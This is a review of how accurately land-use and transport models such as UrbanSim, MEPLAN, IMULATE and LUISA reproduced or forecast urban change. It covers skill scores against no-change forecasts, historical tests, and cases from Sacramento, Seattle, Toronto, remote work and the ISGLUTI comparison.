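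Simple models have the same problem. In many cities richer people live further out. The textbook explanation is that they value space and can afford the commute. Another is that cities could only grow outward, and homes became larger as people became wealthier, so anyone who wanted a large home had to live at the edge. Batty and Torrens point out that both explanations may fit the actual pattern equally well. If a city cleared an old dockyard near the centre and built large houses there, most rich households would stay where they were under the textbook explanation, but many would move in under the other.

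Batty and Torrens don't want modellers to abandon rich models, since leaving out a process known to matter is also an error. They recommend stating which assumptions the data can test, trying out alternative rules, and having other people build rival models of the same city. They also argue that a model that can be tested only in part cannot be validated at all, which seems too strong. A historical test can show that a model forecasts well even if nobody can check its individual mechanisms. But it can't show that the forecasts will stay good when conditions change, because then the mechanisms matter.

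### Scoring the change instead of the level

Even a proper test on unused data can mislead if the modeller scores it badly. A common method is to plot the forecast for each zone against the actual figure and report the correlation, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Here are five zones over ten years:

| Zone | Start | End | Model's forecast for the end |
|---|---|---|---|
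| 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5,300 | 5,000 |

The correlation between the model's forecast and the outcome is 0.987, but the no-change forecast, which repeats the starting column, scores 0.993. Both are high because zone 5 was about five times as large as zone 1 at the start and still is at the end, and any forecast that reflects this will score well. Coulombel and Sturm point out another flaw: a model that always predicted half the true figure would have a perfect correlation.

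A *skill* score avoids both problems by comparing the model's errors with those of the no-change forecast:

skill = 1 − (model's squared error / no-change squared error)

where each squared error is the sum, over all zones, of the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the no-change forecast scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For the five zones the calculation is

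model: 100² + 200² + 300² + 300² + 300² = 320,000
no change: 100² + 100² + 300² + 100² + 300² = 210,000
skill = 1 − 320,000 / 210,000 = −0.52

The model did worse than a forecast of no change, entirely because of zones 2 and 4, where it predicted growth but the population fell. The correlation between predicted and actual changes is −0.75, so the model tended to put growth in the wrong places.

Even this comparison slightly favours the model, because its forecasts were constrained to add up to the correct total of 15,500 people. A forecast that used the same total and simply scaled up every zone by 3.3% would have a squared error of about 144,000, less than half the model's. Simmonds suggests a slightly better-informed forecast for comparison, which shares out the region's households in proportion to existing homes plus the new ones that planners will permit. He thinks a good fit may be "almost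 automatic" for models that receive the future locations of housing and of most jobs as inputs. Coulombel and Sturm similarly point out that the number of households in a zone mostly reflects how many homes it has, so matching the count of all households is little evidence that a model captures who chooses to live there. Counts by income group are a harder test.

Skill scores have limits too. In a quiet decade the no-change forecast has tiny errors, so almost any model looks bad beside it. Planners mostly use the difference between two runs, one with a new railway and one without, and errors that are the same in both runs cancel out. A model with poor skill might therefore still estimate the railway's effect well. But nobody observes the city without the railway, so that estimate can't be checked directly. Simmonds notes that most before-and-after studies end too soon for homes and jobs to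 have moved, while comparisons over decades include the effects of everything else that changed.

In practice, checks are often weaker than any of these. The highway administration's manual suggests, for instance, that the average modelled trip length should be within 5% of the survey average, but adds that meeting every guideline doesn't guarantee a valid model. Travel surveys are usually so small that modellers need every record for estimation and have no separate data for testing. Coulombel and Sturm found that even the historical tests they reviewed did not compare the model with a simple benchmark, and one of them, of UrbanSim in Eugene-Springfield, Oregon, used 1994 as both the calibration year and the test year.

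## How well did the models reproduce change that had already happened?

After four decades of model building, Rodier (2005), in *Verifying the Accuracy of Land Use Models Used in Transportation*, knew of only one earlier historical test of a land-use model. There had been at least one other, according to Chen (2009), in *Validation and Evaluation of Integrated Urban Models*. In 1982 Michael Wegener checked a model of the Dortmund region in Germany against the population of its 30 zones. Chen's thesis reviews such work and tests two models of Hamilton, Ontario. More tests have followed, but they remain rare.

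### Why there are so few tests

Simmonds points out that static adjustment models, such as the Dynamic City Model, can't be tested against historical change because they forecast only the difference that a new railway would make in a given year, which nobody can observe.

Modellers can test whether a model that simulates a city over time reproduces past change, but they face three problems. One is that calibrating such a model also requires data on change. If modellers used the only two consistent censuses for calibration, they have no data left for the test.

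The modeller also needs to know what planners would have allowed, but the records mostly show only what got built. If a field stayed empty from 2001 to 2011, the council may have refused every application, or no builder may have wanted the site. If the modeller opens the field to building, the model may fill it with houses that the council would have refused. Closing it because nothing was built there gives the model part of the answer it is being tested on. Simmonds suggests running the test twice, once with the model predicting new buildings and once with the actual buildings entered.

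The remaining problem is that definitions change. Hamilton had 151 census tracts in 1986 and 177 in 2006, so Chen had to merge the new tracts back into the old ones. Chen took the number of jobs in each tract from commuting tables for 1996 and 2001, but these tables were not available for 2006, so Chen used a different count of jobs for that year.

### Tests on models that had already seen the end year

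Rodier knew of one earlier test, of UrbanSim. Waddell used the model to simulate Eugene-Springfield from 1980 to 1994 and compared its output with actual conditions in 1994. The correlation between simulated and actual levels was about 0.8 for small grid cells and 0.87 to 0.93 for zones. Rodier reports squared correlations, which imply wider ranges of correlations, 0.67 to 0.80 for cells and 0.80 to 0.94 for zones.

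These correlations compare levels, so the results for change are more informative. The simulated change in households came within 50 of the actual change in 57% of zones, and the simulated change in jobs came within 50 in 31%. The area grew only modestly, so a no-change forecast would also have come within 50 households in many zones, but the test did not include that comparison. The simulation missed, among other things, a new shopping mall and workforce cuts at a large plant. Each was one company's decision, and a formula that spreads thousands of jobs across zones cannot predict where or when such an event will happen.

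The end year, 1994, was also the calibration year, so the coefficients already reflected where people and firms had ended up.

Rodier's own test has the same weakness. The Sacramento model, built with MEPLAN, has 71 zones. Rodier gave it the households, jobs and land in each zone in 1990, then the region's actual growth and the changes to its roads and railways over the following decade. The model calculated where the growth would go and how people would travel. Rodier describes this as a test on data not used in calibration, but the same paper states that the regional planning agency had recalibrated the model to 2000.

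The starting data were also imperfect. Rodier had no accurate inventory of vacant and developed land for 1990 and derived one partly from the figures for 2000, according to the longer version of the study, the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Verifying the Accuracy of Land Use Models Used in Transportation*.

The simulation ended with almost 2% too few households and jobs in the region, 25% too much land developed for housing, and 15% too much developed for other uses. Most zones got somewhat too few people and jobs, while outer zones with cheap land got far too many. Rodier suggests two causes. Developers in the model respond too weakly to prices, and each large outer zone joins the road network at a single point, which probably makes it look quicker to reach than it is. Rodier proposes calibrating the model to two dates instead of one, which would probably help but would also use up the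 data needed for the next test.

The household forecast was within 25% of the actual figure in half of the zones, and the job forecast in 30% of them. The summary of results is easy to misread as showing the opposite, because it reports that 56% of zones had errors "within plus/minus 50 percentage points" for jobs, but only 14% for households. That band is centred on the average error, not on zero. The average percentage error for households was +60%, because of a few very large overestimates, so the band runs from +10% to +110% and excludes any zone that the model got exactly right.

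Even the better of these results is weak. A no-change forecast is off by more than 25% only where a zone has grown by more than a third or shrunk by more than a fifth. Some of Sacramento's new suburbs grew faster than that in the 1990s, but I doubt that half of the zones changed so much. Rodier did not compare the model with a no-change forecast. I would guess that the no-change forecast is more accurate in most established areas and the model is more accurate in some of the growing ones.

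The forecast of travel was much closer, with 2.7% too few miles driven in the morning peak, but the "observed" miles came from another run of the same MEPLAN model, calibrated to 2000. Rodier had neither traffic counts nor a large enough survey for that year. The error was also small because two larger errors offset each other. The simulation had 11% too few car trips, but those trips were 9% too long on average. It also had twice as many people cycling as the calibrated run.

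Rodier then reran the model with the 1990 roads and railways unchanged to isolate the effect of the decade's new capacity, which had added 3.8% to the region's lane miles. The simulated effect on residential land exceeded the model's error in only 10% of zones, compared with 31% for households and 65% for jobs and for non-residential land. This standard is harsh because errors common to both runs cancel out when the runs are compared. But nobody knows how much of the error is common, and a planner could not have relied on this model to predict which suburbs would gain housing from a new road.

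Rodier also tried to estimate how much the new capacity had actually increased driving. The full simulation had 2.7% too few miles, so Rodier raised the frozen simulation by 2.7% and compared it with the observed figure. By this method the new capacity had added 4.46% to driving, against 4.38% in the model. The two estimates agree closely because the method in effect raises both simulations by the same percentage, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. It would therefore reproduce the model's estimate whatever effect the new capacity had.

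Planners in the Philadelphia region gave their model, UPlan, even more help. UPlan ranks 50-metre cells by features such as distance to a motorway junction, then fills the best cells first. The planners fitted it to the growth of 1990 to 2000 by trial and error, supplied each county's growth, and restricted development to land that had been developed by 2000. They also added correction factors for the municipalities with the worst errors. The model only had to allocate uses and densities among the sites.

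The average error in growing municipalities was 559 residents and 617 jobs. This equals 5.8% of the average municipality's population in 2000 and 16.6% of its jobs, or 31.7% of the change in population since 1990 and 53.3% of the change in jobs.

### Tests that started from an earlier calibration

The Hamilton test has a cleaner design. IMULATE, McMaster University's model of the area, uses parameters from 1986, and Chen compared its output with data for 1991, 1996, 2001 and 2006. The household results look excellent. The squared correlation between simulated and actual household levels was about 0.99. For growth over each five-year period, which is harder to reproduce, it was 0.96, then 0.93, then 0.90.

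However, Chen had supplied the number of new homes actually built in each zone. A forecast that just added those homes to the old number of households would probably have scored about as well. IMULATE assumes that people fill every new home. By Chen's estimate, they filled over 95% of them in the earlier periods but only about 70% in the last period, which ended in 2006. The simulation therefore added 13,597 households to the region in that period, 60% more than the actual 8,515. The squared correlation for the period is still 0.90, because overestimating every zone by a similar proportion barely lowers it.

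IMULATE reproduced the number of jobs poorly. The user supplies *final demand*, the amount that final buyers spend on each industry's output, and IMULATE calculates the region's jobs from it. With final demand projected forward from 1986, the simulation had 8% too few jobs in 1996 and 24% too few in 2006. It added 1,336 jobs between 2001 and 2006, while the region gained 23,420.

Chen then raised final demand in steps, using the actual number of jobs as the target, until the simulated total for 2006 was less than 4% short. Because the total was calibrated this way, only the distribution of jobs among zones still tests the model, and its accuracy fell steadily. The squared correlation between simulated and actual job levels was 0.87 in 1996, 0.64 in 2001 and 0.51 in 2006. Leaving out the two worst zones raises the 2001 and 2006 figures to 0.79, but nobody could have known in 1986 which zones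 to leave out. The simulation also kept too many jobs in the manufacturing districts, where steelworks were cutting jobs.

The transport half of the model was even less accurate. In 1991 the simulation had three times as many people driving to work in the morning peak as a travel survey found, and in 2006 four times as many. Chen traces the error to an overestimate of the number of workers in each household. Travel times in IMULATE affect where households move, so if that link were strong, such a large error in traffic should have pushed households into the wrong zones. The model still placed them in the right zones, which suggests that new homes almost entirely determined where households went, and that the good household scores are weak evidence about the link between transport and land use.

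Chen also tested IMPACT, a related model of how an ageing population travels. Its builders calibrated the population half of the model on 1996 to 2001, and Chen compared its output with the 2006 census, which they had not used for calibration. Chen judged its forecast of population by age and sex to be good, and its trip estimates were much closer to the survey than IMULATE's. Five years is a short time for a population to change, though. ILUTE simulates every person, household and home in the wider Toronto and Hamilton area. Modellers have run it from 1986 to 2006 and checked it against census and travel survey data for four dates in that period.

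The least flattering of these tests comes from Utah. *UrbanSim* (Waddell, Franklin and Britting, 2003) describes the model's application to the Wasatch Front, the strip of cities around Salt Lake City. A peer review panel suggested running the model from 1997 to 2003 and comparing the result with observed data. This comparison takes up about four pages of a validation chapter that is over a hundred pages long. Most of the rest examines whether the model responds sensibly when the user removes a road or doubles the price of parking.

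The simulation put 987,000 people in Salt Lake County in 2003, when the actual count for 2000 was 877,000. It put 304,000 in Utah County, to the south, where there had already been 365,000 three years earlier. Part of the shortfall was there from the start, because the model's figure for Utah County in 1997 was only 295,000, and the county can hardly have grown by 24% in the next three years. But the simulated growth was wrong as well:

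| County | Share of the four counties' growth, 1990–2000 (actual) | Share of growth, 1997–2003 (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake | 45% | 71% |
| Utah | 30% | 5% |
| Davis | 16% | 11% |
| Weber | 9% | 13% |

Utah County's jobs rose by 53% in the six simulated years, while its population rose by 3%. The jobs result deserves less weight because the regional planning agency thought the job data too unreliable for a proper test.

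Waddell and colleagues blame the switch from the actual land prices used in estimation to the model's simulated prices. The two differed substantially in some places, and simulated people and jobs relocated for several years until the model settled. If this explanation is right, the first few years of a run are the least reliable, and a six-year test measures the model when it performs worst. Some of the movement in longer forecasts would also come from the model adjusting to the switch.

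### A test with rivals

Only one of these tests compared the model with simpler forecasts. In *Integrated Spatial Simulation of Population and Urban Land Use*, Diogo, Jacobs-Crisioni and colleagues (2023) tested LUISA, the European Commission's model of land use and population, which uses 100-metre squares. LUISA is a different kind of model from LUISA2, the urban equilibrium model. They ran it from 1990 to 2015 for the European Union and the United Kingdom, one country at a time. They supplied the actual totals of population and of each land use for every small region, so the test covers only where the model placed people and land uses within those regions. They had also fitted the model's local formulas to changes over the same 25 years, so the test does not show how well it predicts changes outside the data used to fit it.

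LUISA was compared with the no-change forecast and with a forecast that put the correct total area of new housing in a ring around the edge of existing settlements.

For residential land, LUISA beat the no-change forecast in every country. Its overall score was above 75% almost everywhere, mostly because over 98% of the land that was residential in 1990 stayed residential and the model kept it so. In most countries, LUISA put 20% to 40% of new residential land in the right place, with partial credit for near misses. Spain scored highest, at 59%, and Estonia lowest, at 11%. The ring of new housing did nearly as well as LUISA in many countries, and better in Czechia, Latvia, Cyprus, Estonia and Malta.

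LUISA's accuracy depended more on the type of place than on the amount of growth. Without credit for near misses, it correctly placed 56% of new residential land in cities, 35% in towns and suburbs, and 11% in rural areas. The model favours compact growth in well-connected places, so it does well where a country's cities expanded outward and poorly where people built scattered houses in the countryside.

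For population, the no-change forecast, which left everybody where they had been in 1990, was the best in many countries. LUISA's 25 years of simulated movement put more people in the wrong square than that. Giving LUISA the actual map of residential land in 2015 improved its population score by less than one percentage point on average, so most of the error came from its formula for distributing people. Diogo and colleagues think the formula moves too many people out of the countryside and into well-connected towns. This tendency helped LUISA beat the no-change forecast in countries such as Bulgaria and Latvia, where population was falling.

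The results also depend on the size of the squares compared. LUISA was more accurate than both rivals when the modellers compared population over blocks larger than about a kilometre across. This is a fairer test because planners seldom need to know which hectare a family will live in, and because the "observed" population of each small square is itself an estimate, made by spreading official regional figures over built-up land.

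### Comparing the results

| Model and region | Period | Supplied from the record | Fitted to the end year? | Result for levels | Result for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSim, Eugene-Springfield | 1980–1994 | Regional totals | Yes | Correlation of 0.87 to 0.93 for zones | Within 50 households in 57% of zones, within 50 jobs in 31% |
| MEPLAN, Sacramento | 1990–2000 | Regional growth, transport network | Yes | Within 25% for households in half of zones, for jobs in 30% | Not given |
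| UPlan, Philadelphia region | 1990–2000 | County growth, land that was developed | Yes | Average error 5.8% for population, 16.6% for jobs | Average error 31.7% for population, 53.3% for jobs |
| IMULATE, Hamilton | 1986–2006 | New homes in each zone | Only for total jobs | Squared correlation 0.99 for households, 0.51 for jobs by 2006 | Squared correlation 0.90 to 0.96 for households |
| UrbanSim, Wasatch Front | 1997–2003 | Regional totals | No | Utah County 17% below its count of three years earlier | Utah County got 5% of growth, against 30% in the 1990s |
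| LUISA, Europe | 1990–2015 | Regional population and land totals | Yes | Population match of 75% to 85% in most countries | 20% to 40% of new residential land in the right place in most countries |

Regional totals look accurate in most of these tests because the modellers entered them as inputs. Models that calculated a total did much worse. IMULATE underestimated jobs by 24% after twenty years, and the Sacramento model overestimated land development by up to 25%. The tests are therefore good evidence about how well models distribute growth within a region, but very little evidence about whether they can forecast total growth.

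Errors generally shrink as the areas get larger, since a household that the model puts on the wrong street may still be in the right district. The Eugene-Springfield and LUISA results both show this. But combining areas only reduces errors that go in different directions. The Utah simulation repeatedly put too many people in the same county, so adding up its zones made the error easier to see.

The models predicted the locations of jobs less accurately than those of households in Eugene-Springfield, Sacramento, Philadelphia and Hamilton. This is partly because one employer can move or dismiss thousands of people in a single decision, while households choose separately and their average behaviour is fairly stable. In Philadelphia, some of the apparent model error is error in the comparison data, because planners had a full count of residents but estimated jobs from a one-in-six sample. Homes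 are also a better guide to where people live than offices are to where they work, especially if the modeller already knows where the new homes were built.

The largest gap in accuracy is between levels and changes. In Philadelphia, the same population forecast was wrong by 6% for the level and 32% for the change. In Hamilton, the simulated number of households in 2006 was 4% too high, but the simulated growth since 2001 was 60% too high. Planners already know roughly how many people live in each district, and they use a model to learn what will change. LUISA is the only one of the six models with a published comparison against a forecast of no change, and it was often less accurate than that forecast for population in small areas.

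## How did forecasts made in advance fare, and what happened when conditions changed?

Unlike modellers running a historical test, a planner forecasting 2045 has to guess how many people will come, what petrol will cost and which projects politicians will approve. A wrong guess can spoil the forecast, but it can also make the forecast accurate if the guess happens to offset an error in the model's equations.

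### Sacramento's traffic in 2000

Rodier measured the two kinds of error separately in the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Verifying the Accuracy of Regional Models Used in Transportation and Air Quality* (2003), which tested Sacramento's travel model. This corresponds to the transport half of a LUTI model. Its developers had estimated it from a 1991 survey, and Rodier ran it for 2000 with the roads and railways that existed by then. One run used estimates of the region's actual households and jobs that year, and the other used the projections planners had made in 1991.

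| Error in the simulation of 2000 | With actual households and jobs | With households and jobs as projected in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | +5.7% | +11.8% |
| Hours of delay | +17.1% | +38.4% |
| Number of trips | −6.1% | +2.0% |

The planners had expected about 702,000 households and 875,000 jobs, which was 8% and 9% too many. (The study's table seems to have swapped two of the counts, but switching them back gives the percentages it reports.) These fairly small overestimates roughly doubled the errors in driving and delay. Delay is the most sensitive because a few more cars on a nearly full road slow everyone down.

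The last row shows the opposite pattern. The model generated too few trips per household, but the projections contained too many households, so the total was only 2% too high. Judged on the number of trips alone, the run with the wrong inputs would have looked better.

The benchmark was again a model, a newer version recalibrated to a survey from 2000. Both runs used the actual roads, so a real forecast from 1991 could have been further off.

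Errors of this size matter because the decisions depend on much smaller differences. Rodier reports that regional transport plans typically differ from the base case or from the legal limit on emissions by less than 1%. Sacramento met its 1999 limit for nitrogen oxides, about 78 tons a day, by 0.04 tons. Rodier recommends using uncertain models to rank alternatives, since that is easier to defend than relying on a single figure. Ranking helps when choosing between two roads, but it doesn't show whether a plan meets a fixed emissions limit.

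Rodier also concluded that the model understated how much new roads add to driving. In the model, 1% more road capacity led to 0.14% more driving, while Rodier estimated the real increase at 0.22%. The difference comes from an arithmetic error. To remove the model's 5.7% overestimate, Rodier subtracted 5.7% from the run without the new roads instead of dividing by 1.057. Dividing gives 0.14% for the real increase too, because, as in Rodier's later MEPLAN study, the method can only return the model's own estimate. The studies of observed traffic that Rodier cites are better evidence that the model's response was too weak, since they found increases of 0.3% to 1%.

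### London's forecast for 2026

No published comparison of LonLUTI's forecasts with the outcome seems to exist, although the forecasts run from 2001 to 2026 and should be ideal for scoring. Transport for London commissioned the model, which joins the DELTA package to the agency's own travel model and covers London and the East and South East of England in 297 zones. Feldman, Simmonds and colleagues (2010) presented no results in *Land-Use/Transport Interaction Modelling of London*, because they were still refining the model and preparing a new base forecast. Without a forecast for each zone, nobody can check where LonLUTI expected people and jobs to go.

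The paper gives the totals that the modellers entered, which came from the London Plan and government projections. Between 2001 and 2026, population would grow by 16%, households by 27% and jobs by 22%, while the average household would shrink from 2.36 people to 2.17. Census figures show that the population of the three regions grew by nearly a fifth between 2001 and 2021, so it passed the 2026 total at least five years early. The average household did not shrink as projected and still had about 2.4 people in 2021. The jobs projection is harder to check, because the paper gives only a growth rate and official job counts depend on how jobs are defined.

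London's own demographers also projected too few people. DMAG's *2009 Round Demographic Projections for the London Plan* (2010) projected that the city would grow by 1.02 million people, or 13%, between 2011 and 2031, which implies a population of just under 8.9 million in 2031. The 2021 census already counted 8.8 million. Part of the error was in the starting population. The projection implies about 7.8 million Londoners in 2011, but that year's census counted nearly 8.2 million. A LUTI model that used these totals would have had too few people to place, even if it placed them accurately.

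### Seattle without its viaduct

The Alaskan Way Viaduct was an elevated highway along Seattle's waterfront that carried about 110,000 cars a day. An earthquake damaged it in 2001, and officials argued for years about what to replace it with. In *Uncertain benefits*, Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell (2011) used UrbanSim and the region's travel model to forecast commutes in 2020 under two scenarios. In one, the viaduct's replacement had the same capacity. In the other, the city demolished the viaduct in 2010 and did nothing to make up for the loss. They described this second scenario as an unrealistic worst case.

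The forecast covered 22 commutes. For the eight that used the viaduct, the median forecasts were that trips would take 1.5 to 9.2 minutes longer without it, about 6 on average, but the 95% interval for each included zero. The forecast showed no sign of an effect on the other 14.

They calculated these intervals with Bayesian melding, a method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around its forecasts. The travel model had estimated 2005 commutes at about twice their real length, so they halved its times and treated the remaining scatter as the likely error in 2020. A trip forecast at 30 minutes has a 95% interval of about 23 to 39. If the errors in the two scenarios are unrelated, as the calculation seems to assume, the difference between two such trips is uncertain by about 12 minutes either way, which is too uncertain to detect an effect of 6 minutes.

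That is probably too pessimistic, since a badly modelled junction would distort both scenarios in the same way. But the intervals are too narrow in another respect, because every run used the same regional totals of households and jobs. They show that the model could not measure the effect of demolition precisely, but not that the effect would be small. The state's transport department had published forecasts without ranges. On three of the same routes, it expected trips to be 10 to 13 minutes faster with a new elevated highway than with a surface street.

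Neither scenario happened. The viaduct stayed open until 11 January 2019. A tunnel replaced it on 4 February and began charging a toll on 9 November, according to WSDOT's *SR 99 Performance Monitoring* (2021), a report by the same department. Four months later the pandemic reached Washington state. Traffic on the main motorway through downtown fell by as much as 47% that spring, and travel times came close to those on an empty road, according to *An Interactive Data Visualization and Analytics Tool to Evaluate Mobility and Sociability* (2020). By the autumn the tunnel carried 27,600 vehicles a day, down from 75,800 a year earlier, and another major bridge had closed. WSDOT concluded that the pandemic had obscured its data. The forecast for 2020 can't be scored, and any actual commute time inside its interval would be there by luck.

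The closest real equivalent to the worst case was the period of just over three weeks between the viaduct's closure and the tunnel's opening. *Where are the 90,000 cars a day the viaduct used to carry?* (Gutman, 2019) reported that commutes were only slightly longer than average. Traffic was worse during a nine-day closure in 2016, when jams were longer and started earlier, according to MyNorthwest's *Travel times soared, bus ridership dipped during last Alaskan Way Viaduct closure*.

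*Travelers' Adaptive Behaviors in Response to Seattle's Alaskan Way Viaduct Replacement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared travel before and after each step of the project. It found effects on people who regularly used the road and almost none across the region, which agrees with the forecast that any harm would stay local. But this is weak support for the land-use half of the model, because people don't move house over a three-week closure, and the movement of households and firms distinguished this forecast from the state's.

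Wang and colleagues also found that the toll seemed to matter more than the closure. Daily tunnel traffic dropped by 28% in the toll's first months, but neither scenario for 2020 included a toll.

### Twenty years of commuting in Toronto

A model predicts the response to a toll from its coefficient on cost, and the response to a closed road from its coefficient on time. Evidence from Toronto suggests that the time coefficient is more reliable over long periods. Fox, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal transferability of models of mode-destination choice*, used surveys from 1986, 1996, 2001 and 2006, each with more than 50,000 trips between home and work. For each year, they estimated the same kind of logit formula for where people worked and how they got there, then compared the coefficients with those for 1986.

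The coefficients on travel time differed from their 1986 values by 9% to 20% on average, depending on the year and the version of the formula. The coefficients on cost differed by 36% to 161%. The constants, which capture whatever the formula leaves out, much as K-factors do, changed by 51% to 276%, and some switched sign. Fox and colleagues infer that models will predict the effects of faster journeys better than the effects of higher prices. The cost coefficients may have changed partly because incomes in Toronto became more unequal while the surveys didn't record income. The forecasts fitted best when they assumed that people's sensitivity to cost fell in line with growth in output per person.

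They also used the 1986 formula to forecast how people would commute in 1996 and 2006, given the actual jobs, travel times and car ownership in those years.

| | 1986 actual | 1996 actual | 1996 forecast | 2006 actual | 2006 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 68.0% | 73.3% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Car passenger | 9.5% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Public transport | 20.3% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 12.7% | 9.4% |
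| Walking | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Average round trip | 30.6 km | 36.5 km | 33.2 km | 36.0 km | 35.3 km |

The model correctly forecast a shift from public transport to cars but somewhat overstated its size. On the four shares, its skill score against a no-change forecast works out at about 0.78 for 1996 and 0.84 for 2006. That is much better than most of the land-use results, although the modellers did not have to forecast any of the inputs. The 2006 survey leaves out many public transport trips for technical reasons, so the actual public transport share was probably higher than 12.7% and the forecast further off.

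The model forecast the 2006 commuting distance almost exactly, but it got the timing of the increase wrong. Commutes lengthened by 5.9 km between 1986 and 1996 and then stopped lengthening. The model predicted less than half of that increase by 1996, then a further increase that didn't happen. A planner who used the forecast to decide what to build in 1996 would have been badly misled.

It isn't clear whether forecasts get worse as the interval grows. The paper's abstract describes a general decline in accuracy, but its comparison of average accuracy over 5, 10, 15 and 20 years shows no link. Responses to travel time stayed fairly stable over two decades, which is encouraging for this part of the models, but the period contained no abrupt change in how people worked.

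### Working from home

The shift to remote work that began in 2020 is the closest case in this evidence to the disruption that AI might bring. *Spatial Implications of Telecommuting* (Delventhal and Parkhomenko, 2026) reports that up to 8% of paid working days in the United States were remote before the pandemic, and more than a quarter were in late 2024. The share of people working mainly from home increased less. Transportational, a transport blog, cites census figures published by a US government agency in March 2026, which show that this share rose from 5.7% in 2019 to 17.9% in 2021 and then fell to about 13% in 2024.

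Modellers had proposed a way to represent the effects of telework before the shift to home working in 2020. *Working from Home* (2017) proposed a simulation in which each day of telework per week weakens the link between where a household lives and where it works. It anticipated that households might move further out and that people might spend the time they saved on other trips. Economists had been writing about telework and cities since at least 1998. A planner in 2017 could have used such a model to test the effect of moving a quarter of working days into the home, but had no particular reason to choose that share or to expect the change in 2020.

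Delventhal and Parkhomenko circulated the first draft of their quantitative spatial model in October 2020. It divides the mainland United States into 4,502 locations, and some workers can choose how many days to work at home as well as where to live and work. They fitted the model to conditions before 2020, then raised the productivity of home working and reduced workers' dislike of it until the amount of home working matched the level that surveys suggested would last.

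In the simulation, people who can work remotely move to cheaper, less crowded places. People who can't work remotely move toward the centres of large metropolitan areas, where housing close to work has become cheaper. Shops and other local services follow the remote workers outward, while firms that sell to the whole country move in both directions. The average worker lives 45% further from work but spends 25% less time commuting. In total, nearly 5% of the population moves.

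How well does this match what happened?

The predicted changes in residents, jobs and housing costs are positively correlated with the actual local changes since 2019. Differences between cities in house prices and in the share of graduates also appear to have narrowed between 2019 and 2023, broadly as predicted. These results are evidence for the model because it took none of the observed changes as inputs, though it was revised for more than five years while the data came in. Some of the changes probably also had other causes, such as the pandemic itself.

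A positive correlation can't confirm that 5% is the right amount of movement. The extent of home working was an input, and it was hard to guess. A survey in May 2020 suggested that about 17% of paid days would be worked from home after the pandemic. By 2021, surveys suggested between a quarter and a third, which was about right.

Like other quantitative spatial models, this one doesn't predict when changes will happen. LUTI models that run year by year could have forecast the pace of change, but none of the published tests covers these years.

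The data on offices and roads are harder to interpret. *Mapping the Midweek Mountain* (2026) found that office attendance recovered somewhat in 2023 but didn't return to its earlier level. It also counted 35.3% of working days in 2019 as days at home, several times the figure that Delventhal and Parkhomenko use, so the pre-pandemic baseline depends on how researchers define a day at home. Transportational reports that total driving in the United States passed its pre-pandemic level in 2024. This is consistent with the Chicago simulation, in which home working reduced driving only relative to a future without it. Nobody can observe how much Americans would have driven in 2024 had they all returned to the office.

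The hardest thing to forecast was that working from home would last. Lockdowns were temporary, and a model with constant preferences would have predicted that nearly everyone would return to the office once they ended. Delventhal and Parkhomenko list several possible reasons why that didn't happen. People may have found that they liked working at home, firms may have learned how to manage it, or each worker may prefer the office only while colleagues are there. If the last is true, the same preferences and technology can support two outcomes, and a large enough shock can move a city from one to the other. *A new equilibrium* (Ketter, Morris and Yu, 2025) uses similar language in its study of how lockdowns led to lasting work from home in Australia. Calibrating a model to the years before 2020 would have revealed only the outcome people were already in.

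## How far do the answers depend on the model and its inputs?

A planning agency usually has one land-use model and runs it a few times for each forecast. Those runs don't show how far the forecast depends on the choice of model or on its inputs. To find out, an international group in the 1980s put the same list of policies through several models, and later researchers ran a single model many times with different inputs.

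### Nine models and forty policies

In 1981 Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory invited modelling teams to compare their work. Nine teams from seven countries formed the International Study Group on Land-Use/Transport Interaction (ISGLUTI), whose work Webster and Paulley describe in *An International Study to Compare Land-Use/Transport Models and Evaluate Urban Policies*. Each team ran its model on the city it was built for, from Amersfoort, with 153,000 people, to Tokyo, with nearly 28 million. The study included about 40 tests. Some changed land use, for example by moving half of the inner city's non-service jobs to the outskirts. Others made public transport free, quadrupled the cost of running a car, or added an orbital motorway. The teams simulated 20 years with each policy and compared the result with a base forecast without it.

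Seven of the nine models produced results. The Swedish model, SALOC, searched for the best plan for a city and couldn't predict the effect of a given policy, and the ITLUP team lacked the resources to run any tests.

The models mostly agreed on the direction of each effect. Jobs responded more than residents to the cost of travel, and shops responded more than other services. Cheaper public transport and higher taxes on car use slowed the movement of jobs to the suburbs, while more expensive parking in the centre sped it up. Faster roads and railways drew jobs toward the centre and let residents spread outward.

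They disagreed about how much would change, and occasionally about the direction. Most of the differences have a cause in the equations.

| Model | City | How it responded | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMERSFOORT | Amersfoort | Residents move a lot | Jobs can't move in response, so residents do all the adjusting |
| CALUTAS | Tokyo | Residents respond strongly to travel speeds, jobs hardly at all | Firms and residents don't compete for land |
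| DORTMUND | Dortmund | Total population and jobs move little | It has the most feedback links, which dampen changes |
| LILT | Leeds | Residents move little, jobs a lot | Jobs push residents out, and housing is limited |
| MEP | Bilbao | Residents respond weakly to travel costs | Density adjusts to keep housing costs fairly stable |
| OSAKA | Osaka | Residents and jobs move in the same direction when speeds change | Firms and residents don't compete for land |
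| TOPAZ | Melbourne | Weak response to general changes in travel cost | Such changes barely alter the plan it considers best |

Webster and Paulley concluded that nobody could say whether the strong or the weak responses were more realistic. But the reasons in the table give some grounds for choosing between them. Jobs do move over 20 years, so AMERSFOORT's residents probably move too much. The comparison also exposed clear mistakes. DORTMUND's method of predicting car ownership gave odd results when travel costs changed, and its developers later corrected it.

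Every model had run on a different city, so a difference between two forecasts could come from the model or from the city. A second phase tried to separate the two effects by exchanging models and data. Four models ran on Dortmund: the local one, LILT, MEP and MEP's successor MEPLAN. Four also ran on Leeds, but the group considered the results of only two comparable. The teams cut the list of tests to about 20. Moving models between cities was harder than they had expected, because each model suited the data and character of its home city. They filled gaps in the data with output from the home model, so the other models were not fully independent of it.

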